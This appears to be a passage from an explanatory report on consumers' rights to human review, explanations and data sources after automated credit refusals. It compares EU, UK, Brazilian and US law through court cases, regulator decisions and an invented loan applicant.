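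A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states had to apply theirs from 20 November 2026. If a country is late, a consumer generally cannot enforce the directive against a private bank. France applied the new rights on time, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026). A French lender that refuses an application after an automated assessment must tell the applicant that the assessment was automated, that she has a right to human intervention, and how to contest the decision. A program that applies fixed rules and thresholds counts as automated processing even if it doesn't use AI.

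The duty to inform applicants could matter as much as the right to human review, because people who do not know about a review will not request one. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know that they could ask for human intervention when a system decides about them.

The French rules do not oblige the lender to reach a different result. According to La Pause Info, their purpose is to have a person consider the file and the objection instead of automatically repeating the same answer. The directive does not specify how thoroughly this person must investigate, but it also requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using "relevant and accurate information" (quoted in Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*). If the invented applicant objects that the reported default is not hers, a reviewer who repeats the assessment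 without checking the entry will struggle to show that the information was accurate. This is probably the best argument in EU credit law for giving reviewers access to source records, though it is an inference from two provisions and not an express rule.

The directive does not cover mortgages or business loans, and it generally excludes loans above 100,000 euros. Applicants for these loans depend on Article 22 and any further protection in national law.

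### What the AI Act adds

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk AI systems, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The Act covers only AI systems, so it probably excludes a scorecard whose points people set entirely by hand, but it would cover the invented lender's boosted-tree model.

Article 14 mainly applies to the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Article 26 applies to the lender, as the company using the system. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. It must also keep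 the system's logs and, to the extent that it controls the input data, make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

These duties could improve reviews, since an employee with training and authority is less likely to review cases in name only. But they do not entitle an applicant to have someone look at her case again. Data can also be representative overall and still include a false entry in one person's file.

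Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt from the high-risk category. If a fraud filter blocked the invented applicant because someone had misused her name, the lender would not owe her these protections for the filter's decision, even if its scoring model were high-risk. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such general exemption, and part of the Uber fine concerned accounts that software had suspended on suspicion of fraud.

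Lenders were originally due to comply with the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending regulation came into force, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The EU adopted this regulation, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, separately from the changes to the GDPR. It postponed the rules for Annex III systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to 2 December 2027, according to NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The delay applies to Articles 14 and 26.

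It is less certain whether Article 86 applies yet. It gives a person a right to an explanation from the user of a high-risk system if a decision based on the system's output significantly affects her and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) says that the new dates concern Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) explains that provisions without a date of their own still apply from August 2026. On a literal reading, Article 86 may therefore apply already. But the rules that define high-risk systems are in Chapter III, and until they apply it is hard to say which systems Article 86 could cover.

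Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring because the Consumer Credit Directive already gives borrowers a right to an explanation. The third paragraph of Article 86 limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the same right.

For an ordinary consumer loan this seems right, or nearly so. The directive requires the lender to explain both the assessment of creditworthiness and the effect of the processing on the decision, so Article 86 would add little. Article 86 also covers the main elements of the decision, which might include a rule outside the model's logic, for example if the invented lender refused everyone with an unpaid default regardless of score.

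Górski's conclusion is less convincing for credit that the directive does not cover. A self-employed person who applies for a business loan gets no explanation under Article 18. If the lender's employee plays a real part in the refusal, the applicant also has no claim under the GDPR's rules for solely automated decisions. Article 86 could then give her the only right to an explanation she has under these laws, but it would not give her a review.

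### Credit limits, closed accounts and insurance

Scores also influence decisions about existing customers and about products other than loans. The table shows how the EU rules apply to the most common of these decisions. Several entries are interpretations of the legal texts that no court has yet confirmed.

| Decision | GDPR Article 22, if software decides alone | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act's high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
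|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a higher credit limit | If the effect is significant | If the lender reassesses creditworthiness | If an AI system evaluates creditworthiness |
| Cut to an existing limit | If the effect is significant | Doubtful | If an AI system evaluates creditworthiness |
| Closure of an account | Yes | Generally no | Only if a creditworthiness system is behind it |
| Refusal of a phone contract | Probably | Only if the customer would buy the phone on credit | If an AI system evaluates creditworthiness |
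| Price of insurance | If the effect is significant | No | Life and health insurance only |

The directive requires a new assessment before a significant increase in the amount of credit, which brings many requests for a higher limit within Article 18. The right to a review does not extend to a cut in the limit, because it concerns the decision to grant credit. A customer whose limit is cut would have to rely on Article 22 and show that the cut affected her significantly. Losing the credit that pays for this month's rent would probably qualify, but losing 200 euros of unused credit might not.

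Closing an account ends a contract, so it has a legal effect, and Article 22 clearly covers it if no human takes part. The SCHUFA judgment extends this to bureaus, since the CJEU referred to scores that a company uses to establish, implement or terminate a contract. If the account is closed for suspected fraud, the exemption in the AI Act removes the system from the high-risk category, and Article 22 becomes the customer's main protection.

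Article 22 can also apply when no one has asked for credit. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on potential customers before visiting their homes. Insurance is harder to classify because a model may raise the price without refusing anyone. A price the customer cannot afford has much the same effect as a refusal, but a small surcharge may not be significant. The AI Act avoids this question for life and health insurance by listing risk assessment and pricing as high-risk uses, but it does not list car or home insurance.

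### The United Kingdom's different default

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply from 5 February 2026. Rijo describes the main change as a reversal of the default. A company may now make significant decisions by automated means if it provides safeguards, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health data. A British lender therefore no longer needs to show that automation is necessary for the contract or that the applicant consented.

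After an automated refusal, a British applicant has much the same rights as before. The lender must tell her about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also writes the test for token human involvement into law, by treating a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. In judging whether involvement was meaningful, a company must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling, which includes credit scoring.

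The UK differs more from the EU when a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. Articles 22A to 22D do not cover such decisions, and the new Consumer Credit Directive does not apply in the UK. If a British loan officer seriously considers an application but relies on a false default in the bureau's file, these articles do not entitle the applicant to have another person review it. In France, the applicant would have that right if the lender had used automated processing in the assessment.

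## What Europe and Brazil require to be disclosed about the data

An applicant who asks for a review needs to know what to object to. In the EU, she can find out through the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people ask a company what personal data it holds about them, where the data came from and, if software made a decision about them, how it did so. Only the applicant has this right, so a lender's reviewer cannot use it to make a credit bureau answer, but the applicant can share what she learns with the reviewer.

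The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on what this right means for credit scores.

### The 10-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract for 10 euros a month with a woman the judgment calls CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit bureau formerly called Bisnode, had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient in an automated assessment.

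CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the logic of the assessment. The bureau went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to disclose nothing further. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that she could not understand from this how the bureau had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the bureau disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the bureau had done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court.

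That court noticed that the information the bureau had given CK, including the score, showed very good credit standing, but the assessment used against her had rated her as unable to pay even 10 euros a month. Even a good explanation of the favourable score would not have helped her contest the refusal.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the bureau had to disclose. The expert listed:

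- the personal data that the bureau had turned into factors, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the bureau gave CK for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age range;
- a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers.

With the first four items, CK could have recalculated her score. The fifth would have let her check whether the bureau was telling the truth, because a made-up rule would probably not fit a year of other people's scores.

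Even this list would not have told her who supplied the data. When the Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU, it asked whether the bureau must also provide "information on the origin of the parameters or input variables".

### What the CJEU required

The CJEU did not go through the proposals one by one. The table sets its reasoning beside them.

| Proposed disclosure | The CJEU's position |
|---|---|
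| The applicant's data | She must be able to understand which of her data the company used |
| The formula | A complex formula alone is not an explanation, and the company need not always disclose the full algorithm |
| The value given to each factor, and the intervals | No specific ruling, but it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result |
| Other people's scores | If the company objects, an authority or court must see the material and decide |
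| The origin of the inputs | No answer |

In general, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. In CK's case, this means that if the assessment used against her differed from the one the bureau showed her, the bureau has to explain how it reached the unfavourable result and why the two differ.

The CJEU also held that a model's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, since few applicants could follow either. So a lender must explain a boosted-tree model even if it contains several hundred trees, and sending the applicant the trees would not be enough.

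The English text of the judgment requires that she understand which data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the addition is probably right, because a list of data would hardly explain a procedure without an account of their effect.

The lender might tell the invented applicant whether she would have reached the cut-off of 610 with no default on file, or with an income of 2,600 euros. These counterfactuals would show her which objection is worth making. Unlike the expert's list, they would not let her recalculate her score, so she would have to trust that the lender had described its model correctly.

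### Checking whether the data are correct

The Vienna court asked whether the explanation must be full enough for the applicant to check that the decision was actually based on the information the company provided. Otherwise, it argued, a company could give false information and the right to an explanation would be worthless.

In paragraph 63, the CJEU held that the applicant's right to check the accuracy of their data comes from the opening sentence of Article 15(1), which gives people access to their personal data, and not from point (h), which covers the logic of automated decisions.

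This division follows from the purposes the court assigned to each provision. The explanation under point (h) mainly helps the applicant exercise her rights to state her view and contest an automated decision. Access to the data lets her find errors and use other rights, such as having false data corrected or erased. The opening sentence already guaranteed that access, so the court did not need to read it into point (h).

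The division helps applicants in one respect: they can demand their data, including the score, even when a loan officer rather than software made the decision. The CJEU noted that if the bureau had never given CK the profile it prepared for the phone operator, she could obtain it through her right of access.

The drawback is that she has to combine two answers. The first lists the data a company holds, perhaps dozens of entries, without showing which affected the score. The second explains the score but does not have to let her check each entry.

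An applicant can also see her data without being able to verify them. The invented applicant knows what she earns, so she may be better placed than any reviewer to notice that 1,900 euros a month is wrong. If she sees a default she does not recognise, she can say so, but to prove that it is not hers she has to find out who reported it.

### Where the data came from

If a company did not collect an applicant's data from her, Article 15(1)(g) of the GDPR lets her ask for "any available information as to their source". This is the nearest thing in the GDPR to a right to traceability, and like the right of access to the data, it applies whether or not software made the decision.

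Because the duty covers only "available" information, a company must share what it knows about a source but is not expressly required to investigate what it never recorded. If a bureau overwrote the name of the original furnisher when a debt was transferred, it may have nothing to disclose. Under the GDPR's preamble, a company may give general information if it cannot give the exact origin of data that come from several places. An applicant asking about a figure like the 85% credit use could then be told only "banks and public registers," when she needs to know which bank reported an outdated limit.

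The source is also only the company that supplied the data. The bureau can name the company that reported the default without having the invoice as evidence. Each company may know only where it got the data itself. If the invented applicant asks the lender about the default, the lender can name the bureau. The bureau might name a debt collector, and the collector might name the business that sold it the debt. Companies normally have one month to answer a request, so three requests in a row could take three months.

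Companies still take a risk if they say they do not know where their data came from, though. The GDPR separately requires them to keep personal data accurate and to be able to show that they do. A bureau that cannot say who reported a default will find it hard to show that the default is accurate. These requirements give companies a reason to record their sources, but do not expressly oblige them to record each one.

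Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), applied point (g) in a case against the credit bureau KSV1870. In October 2023 an energy supplier had welcomed a man as a new customer by email and then, within a minute, refused him because of his credit rating. He asked the bureau where his data came from. The bureau named "KSV 1870", which belongs to the same group of companies, as the source of some of the data, mainly addresses. The bureau later told the authority that it was not the original source and entered data from public registers. The authority found that these contradictory answers left him unable to tell where his data came from, and that the bureau had violated his right to know.

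The decision requires a clear and consistent answer about sources. It does not settle how thoroughly a company must search, because the authority objected to a contradiction, not a missing record. The decision was not final, and the privacy organisation noyb (2025), which represented the man, expected an appeal.

### Grounds for withholding information

Companies have most often relied on trade secrets. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. According to Blasek (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2014, under the law before the GDPR, that this protection covered a bureau's score formula, the weights of its elements and the comparison groups. Austria went further in section 4(6) of its data protection act, under which the right of access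 generally gives way to trade secrets.

The CJEU ruled out such general exclusions. The interests must be weighed in each case, and the result cannot be a refusal to provide any information at all. The Austrian provision is still on the statute book, as datenschutz notizen points out, but courts and authorities may no longer apply it.

Secrecy is a weaker argument for withholding sources than for withholding weights. A competitor might pay for a bureau's weights but would gain little from learning that a certain phone company reported one woman's unpaid bill. A bureau's full list of furnishers might be valuable, but a single applicant would learn only which of them had reported on her.

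Disclosure is harder when other people's data are involved, and the evidence of a mix-up may be exactly that kind of data. If the hypothetical applicant's default belongs to another woman with the same name, the contract shows that woman's date of birth and address. These details would clear the applicant, but she isn't entitled to see them. The CJEU said that companies should, where possible, choose a way of providing access that does not infringe other people's rights. The bureau could, for instance, confirm that the date of birth on the contract differs from the applicant's without revealing it.

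The judgment does not deal with fraud rules that applicants could game. Suppose a lender blocks any application whose phone number has appeared in four others that day. Disclosing that threshold would show fraudsters how many applications they could submit with one number. Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU or national law restrict the right of access, but only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of fundamental rights. A lender cannot create such an exception for itself. If no law provides one, it would have to argue that the rule is a trade secret or that disclosure would harm others. Even then, it could probably tell an applicant that her phone number caused the refusal without revealing the threshold, which would let her explain, for example, that she got the number only last week.

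Such compromises are harder under money-laundering rules. EU law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported a suspicion about her, and even admitting that it is withholding something could alert her. Under Article 23, a law that restricts access need not require that people be told about the restriction if telling them would defeat its purpose. An applicant may therefore receive an incomplete answer without knowing that anything was left out.

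None of these grounds prevents a lender from showing its own data and model to its own reviewer. They limit what the applicant receives.

### Who decides what stays secret, and how long it takes

A company that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or court handling the case. The authority or court weighs the applicant's interest against that of the company or third party and may order full, partial or no disclosure. Authorities can demand the information they need, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy. In a circular issued twelve days after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) told Austria's credit bureaus that it would follow this procedure immediately and could fine bureaus that did not cooperate.

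The procedure depends on the company identifying what is secret. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a case in which a credit bureau claimed trade secrets but did not submit them for examination, despite the court's repeated requests. The bureau had also suggested that it held no specific scores for the complainant, but the proceedings showed that it had sent companies scores in 2016 and 2018 that indicated very good creditworthiness. In May 2025, more than six years after the December 2018 complaint, the court rejected the secrecy claim and gave the bureau four weeks to explain itself.

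CK waited about as long. More than five years passed between the ruling in her favour and the CJEU's judgment, including 14 months when her case was on hold until the CJEU had decided the SCHUFA case. The phone contract would have cost about 640 euros over the full period. After the judgment, the Vienna court still had to decide what the bureau had to disclose to her.

Later cases should be faster now that the CJEU has answered the main legal questions. The Datenschutzbehörde decided the KSV1870 complaint in 13 months, but that is still far too slow for someone who needs a loan this month, and an appeal could add years. A complaint to an authority is free, while going to court can be expensive even for someone who largely gets the information she wanted, as a case in Bayreuth showed.

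### How courts and authorities have applied the judgment

In that case, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about 2,500 to 3,000 euros, and all of them had refused her. The court ordered the credit bureau to tell her, for each score it had sent out, which stored data it had used and what the score would have been without each item. If several similar items made no difference individually, the bureau had to group them and state the score without the whole group. Otherwise, if someone had two unpaid bills on file and removing either one left the score unchanged, the bureau could misleadingly report that neither mattered.

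The court rejected the bureau's claim to secrecy and awarded the woman 3,000 euros in damages. But it dismissed other claims, and she had to pay three quarters of the costs. She had not asked who supplied each item, and the order does not cover it.

The woman known as OQ, whose complaint led to the SCHUFA judgment, also won an explanation when her case returned to the court in Wiesbaden. The court ruled on 19 November 2025 according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, or on 19 December according to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce. SCHUFA had given her a score of 85.96%, which the lender classed as significantly increased to high risk although her file showed no missed payments. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must name the data it used, rank them by influence, explain why they help predict repayment and say how changes would alter the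 score. It may keep its formula and comparison groups secret. The judges saw little reason for further secrecy because SCHUFA had already announced its new score with published points.

The Bayreuth order would be more useful to a reviewer than the Wiesbaden ranking. The invented applicant would learn from a ranking which of her three inputs counted most. Under the Bayreuth order, she would learn what her score would have been without the default, so she and the reviewer would know whether a successful dispute could raise her score to 610.

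The Datenschutzbehörde demanded a similar level of detail from KSV1870. The bureau had explained that each variable could have a positive, negative or neutral effect, which the authority called trivial because no other effect is conceivable. The authority ordered the bureau to disclose the specific data, the statistical principles and the influence of each input. The energy supplier also had to explain its decision, even though the authority accepted that automating the decision was lawful given 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month.

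HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports the largest of the fines for unexplained card refusals. An unnamed financial company had automatically refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and did not answer adequately when they asked for reasons. The Hamburg regulator fined it 492,000 euros, considerably reduced because the company had cooperated and improved its procedures. The company accepted the fine. The announcement does not cite the CJEU's judgment, and the duty to explain such refusals predates that judgment. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision* records that in May 2023 Berlin's regulator fined a bank 300,000 euros over an automated card refusal.

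Other courts have refused to order an explanation because the applicant had not shown that an automated decision had been made. LG München II (2025), a regional court, found no such decision and added that the bureau could in any case keep its algorithm secret. If this means that a bureau may decide for itself what to withhold, it is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's judgment of five weeks earlier.

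The courts disagree partly about who must prove that a lender relied on the score. The Bayreuth court presumed that companies that pay for a bureau's scores rely on them, so the bureau had to show otherwise. The woman only had to establish that particular companies had refused her. OLG Nürnberg (2025), a higher regional court, placed the burden on the applicant, reasoning that the bureau doesn't know how the lender decides either. That may be true, but as the Bayreuth court pointed out, the bureau can at least ask its own customers.

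In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled that point (h) applies only if there has been an actual decision about the person. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score with a bureau. Companies of this kind could automatically refuse to let customers pay later, but the lower court had not established that this one had refused him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof therefore annulled the order for an explanation, more than five years after the man first asked for his data in April 2021.

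An applicant who knows that a lender refused her, but not how it decided, is therefore best off asking the lender first. For consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive now entitles her to an explanation even if an employee made the final decision. For a phone contract without credit, she may still have to prove how the company reached its decision, even though she cannot see its internal process. Under either law, she can ask for her data and their sources without having to prove that automation was involved.

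### Brazil's right to ask for the sources

Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), the highest court for most questions of federal law, addressed the sources of the data behind credit scores in 2015, ten years before the CJEU left them aside. Its *Súmula 550*, a short statement of settled case law, allows companies to use credit scores without the consumer's consent, but consumers can ask for clarification about the personal information that counted in the calculation and its sources.

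This right has advantages over Article 15. It applies whether or not software made the decision, and it ties the sources to the score, so the hypothetical applicant could ask in one request which data counted against her and who supplied them. In the EU she would have to combine an explanation under point (h) with a list of sources under point (g). The súmula also doesn't limit disclosure to "available" information, as point (g) does, although a Brazilian company can hardly name a source it never recorded.

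Brazil's rule is much less detailed than the European rules. It provides for clarification rather than copies of documents, so the applicant might learn which company reported a default without seeing the contract. It does not specify how precise the answer must be or how quickly it must come.

It also does not release credit bureaus from the rules on their databases. In a later case, a credit-history company had made people's personal details available to its customers without telling those people or asking for their consent. The STJ (2024) stated that Súmula 550 concerns scoring specifically, and held the company liable for damages. A bureau may calculate a Brazilian consumer's score without her consent, but this does not entitle it to pass on the personal data behind the score.

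## What United States law requires: reasons and sources

US federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit and, in many cases, to disclose where their information came from, but it gives borrowers no general right to have a person reconsider the refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons. Most of the rules about sources are in the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs credit bureaus and the companies that use their reports. Lenders often combine what both laws require in a single adverse action notice.

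Suppose the invented applicant lives in the United States and her figures are in dollars. She can dispute the default with the credit bureau, which must investigate. If the bureau deletes the default, federal law does not require the lender to reopen her application, so she may have to apply again. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) has asked Congress for safeguards against "black boxes" in finance, including robust enforcement of existing law and oversight of the industry.

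### Specific reasons under Regulation B

A lender must give notice when it takes "adverse action". This includes refusing an application, and also closing an account or worsening its terms, unless the lender does the same to substantially all accounts of that class. An informal answer can count as a refusal. According to the CFPB, a lender has refused an application if it tells someone that it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy in her record. Unlike the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, Regulation B also covers business credit, although the notice rules for businesses are looser.

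For a consumer loan, the lender has 30 days to send the notice. The notice must give the reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Regulation B says that failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason, so the lender could not just tell the invented applicant that her score of 560 was below 610. It would have to name the default, her use of credit or her income, depending on which counted most.

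A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had lived at the address too briefly. By the same logic, the lender could write "income" without stating the $1,900 figure. If its software had missed a second salary, the applicant would learn that her income counted against her but not that the lender had the wrong amount.

The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods for choosing the principal reasons in a scoring system, and allows any other that produces substantially similar results. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and select the factors where she falls furthest short. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the cut-off, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

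The choice can change the answer. Suppose the lender used a scorecard, and the applicant fell short of the averages by these invented amounts:

| Factor | Points below applicants who just passed | Points below all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported defaults | 10 | 40 |
| Debts as a share of credit limits | 27 | 25 |
| Monthly income | 18 | 15 |

If she is compared with applicants who just passed, her use of credit is the main reason, because many of them also have a default and hers barely sets her apart. If she is compared with all applicants, the default is the main reason. Here the notice would probably list all three factors. But the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so with a scorecard of twenty factors, the default could be left off the list under one method and not the other. If the default belonged to somebody else and the notice left it out,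 she could miss the chance to catch the mistake.

A boosted-tree model has no fixed points to compare, so the lender first has to calculate how much each input contributed.

The commentary also covers decisions made partly or wholly by people. If a loan officer decides, the reasons must relate to the factors in the file that the officer actually reviewed. If an officer assesses an applicant with a middling score and refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the assessment. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a certain mark on their record, it must name that mark. So a lender that voluntarily offers human review should record what its reviewer relied on. If the reviewer accepts the applicant's payslips and upholds the refusal only because of the default, the original notice no longer describes the decision.

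### Naming the bureau and its sources

Regulation B requires the lender to explain which factors counted, but not where it got the data behind them. The FCRA partly fills this gap. If a refusal rests even partly on a bureau's report, the lender must give the applicant the bureau's name, address and telephone number. Under the U.S. Code (2022), the lender must also notify the applicant of the right to get a free copy of the report within 60 days and to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it.

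The same notice must state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. This is almost the reverse of the SCHUFA judgment, but the lender must still give the applicant its own reasons, whether or not software made the decision.

If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four, in order of their effect. These factors do not replace the reasons required under Regulation B, as the CFPB (2024) pointed out in a circular it has since withdrawn. For example, an applicant's score might be low because of a short credit history, but the lender might have refused the loan because of her income. If she received only the key factors, she could spend weeks correcting her credit file without addressing the reason for the refusal.

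The invented applicant could find out from the notice which bureau supplied the default, then request her file from that bureau. The FCRA requires the bureau to disclose the information in the file and, with a narrow exception for certain investigative reports, the sources of that information, so she could also learn which company reported the default. Unlike the GDPR, the FCRA does not limit the bureau's duty to "available" information about sources.

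However, the file may have changed since the refusal. If a bank has since updated her credit limit, she will see the new limit, and the outdated one that produced the 85% may be gone. Someone still has to check the lender's records to establish what the model received.

### One rent history, three sets of rights

A lender's duty to disclose a source depends on the kind of source. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history, where the rights of a borrower who is refused credit depend on how the lender obtained that history.

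Suppose the lender refuses the applicant partly because she paid her rent late twice last year. Regulation B entitles her to the reason in every case, which might be worded as "rental payment history". The table shows what the FCRA adds.

| Who supplied the rent history | What the lender must tell her | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|
| A credit bureau | The bureau's name and contact details | Get a free copy, ask for the sources and dispute errors with the bureau |
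| Her landlord, directly | That she has 60 days to ask in writing for the nature of the information | Find out what the information was and take it up with the landlord |
| The applicant herself | Nothing further | Check the lender's reason against her own documents |

If the landlord gives the information directly to the lender, the applicant is entitled to less. The lender must disclose the "nature" of the information if she asks, but need not name the landlord. She can probably guess who reported on her rent, but the source of information about her job or spending would be harder to guess. She also gets no free report, and no bureau investigates if she disputes the information.

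Whether a supplier counts as a bureau is not always obvious. The Fair Credit Reporting Act's term is "consumer reporting agency", which covers anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, for a fee or on a cooperative nonprofit basis, to provide reports to others. A company that gathers payment records from thousands of landlords and sells them to lenders fits this description, even if few tenants have heard of it, but a landlord who tells a lender about his own tenant does not. A rent-payment app that passes on a tenant's record at her request is harder to classify, and the answer may depend on what the app does with the data before sending them.

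If the lender's system stores only "late rent payments: 2", the lender cannot tell from this which notice to send the applicant. It cannot send everyone the bureau notice, because that notice must name a particular bureau, and a bureau that never held the record cannot correct it. An input can also combine sources. If one late payment came from a bureau and the other from the landlord, the lender may have to send both notices, because each duty applies even when the information was only part of the reason for the decision.

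The FCRA does not expressly require lenders to trace every input, but a lender cannot reliably comply with the law unless it records who supplied each value. This includes the source of the hypothetical applicant's estimated income of $1,900. She might have uploaded her bank statements, her bank might have sent them, or a data company might have collected them and calculated the estimate itself. If that company counts as a consumer reporting agency, she can request her file from it and dispute the figure with it directly.

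### What the CFPB withdrew in 2025

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including two circulars on algorithmic credit refusals and an advisory opinion on credit bureaus' duty to disclose their files (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

| Withdrawn document | What it had said | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Circular 2022-03 | Lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex to identify them easily | ECOA and Regulation B require specific reasons and make no exception for complex models |
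| Circular 2023-03 | Lenders may not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it is not the real one | Regulation B's appendix on the forms contains the same rule |
| File disclosure opinion, 2024 | Bureaus must disclose a complete file, including both the original source of an item and any intermediary | The FCRA requires bureaus to disclose the information in the file and its sources |

The circulars were never binding. Circular 2023-03 described itself as a general statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements on outside parties. Its main conclusion came from Regulation B, which a lender does not satisfy by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". A lender that now omitted reasons because its model was a black box would still violate Regulation B.

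The withdrawal of Circular 2023-03 removes the CFPB's account of how specific a reason has to be. The circular said that if a lender's algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate as a reason, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted income. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to disclose the type of shop or goods. Courts may well reach the same conclusions from the wording of Regulation B, but lenders can no longer rely on the CFPB's examples.

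The loss of the file disclosure opinion could matter more for tracing data, because the FCRA does not specify how far back a "source" goes. Suppose a phone company sold the applicant's debt to a collector, which reported it through a data vendor. Under the opinion, the bureau would have had to name both the vendor and the original source. A bureau might now argue that naming the vendor is enough, which would leave the applicant to trace the data back through the other companies herself.

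On the same day, the CFPB withdrew its opinion that a credit bureau matching records by name alone did not meet its duty to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. That duty remains in the FCRA, so someone whose file contains a namesake's default can still rely on it.

Other authorities, including banking regulators and state attorneys general, can also enforce these laws, and in many cases consumers can sue. If the CFPB focuses less on notices, an applicant may still win a case, but she is more likely to have to bring it herself.

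### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted credit programmes designed for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes alters the rules on notices. A copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 24 August 2026, still contains the provision that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

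The end of the effects test does change what an applicant can do with the reason she is given. Under that test, she could challenge a neutral-looking criterion because it disproportionately excluded a protected group, such as people of one race, unless the lender had a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The CFPB now interprets ECOA as not allowing such claims. Lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic. An applicant may therefore receive an accurate notice about an unusual input but have less scope to object to it, although Cooley notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws may still allow claims based on effects.

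### Bank supervision in 2026

Federal supervisors also examine how banks manage their models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

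The new guidance includes a critical review of data quality in model testing, but it does not call for banks to record where each applicant's data came from. It defines a model as a complex method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes simple arithmetic and software that applies fixed rules. The hypothetical lender's boosted-tree model meets this definition. The program that adds up the applicant's salary payments might not, although an error in it could lead the lender to deny the loan.

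A bank that buys a model from a vendor may not receive the code, data or methodology. The guidance allows for this and recommends that the bank learn about the model's design and development data, and monitor its results. To review a single refusal, the bank would also need a vendor contract that gives it access to the applicant's input values and source records.

The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), about the technology that banks already use. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean both what it used to call artificial intelligence and that technology's future promise.

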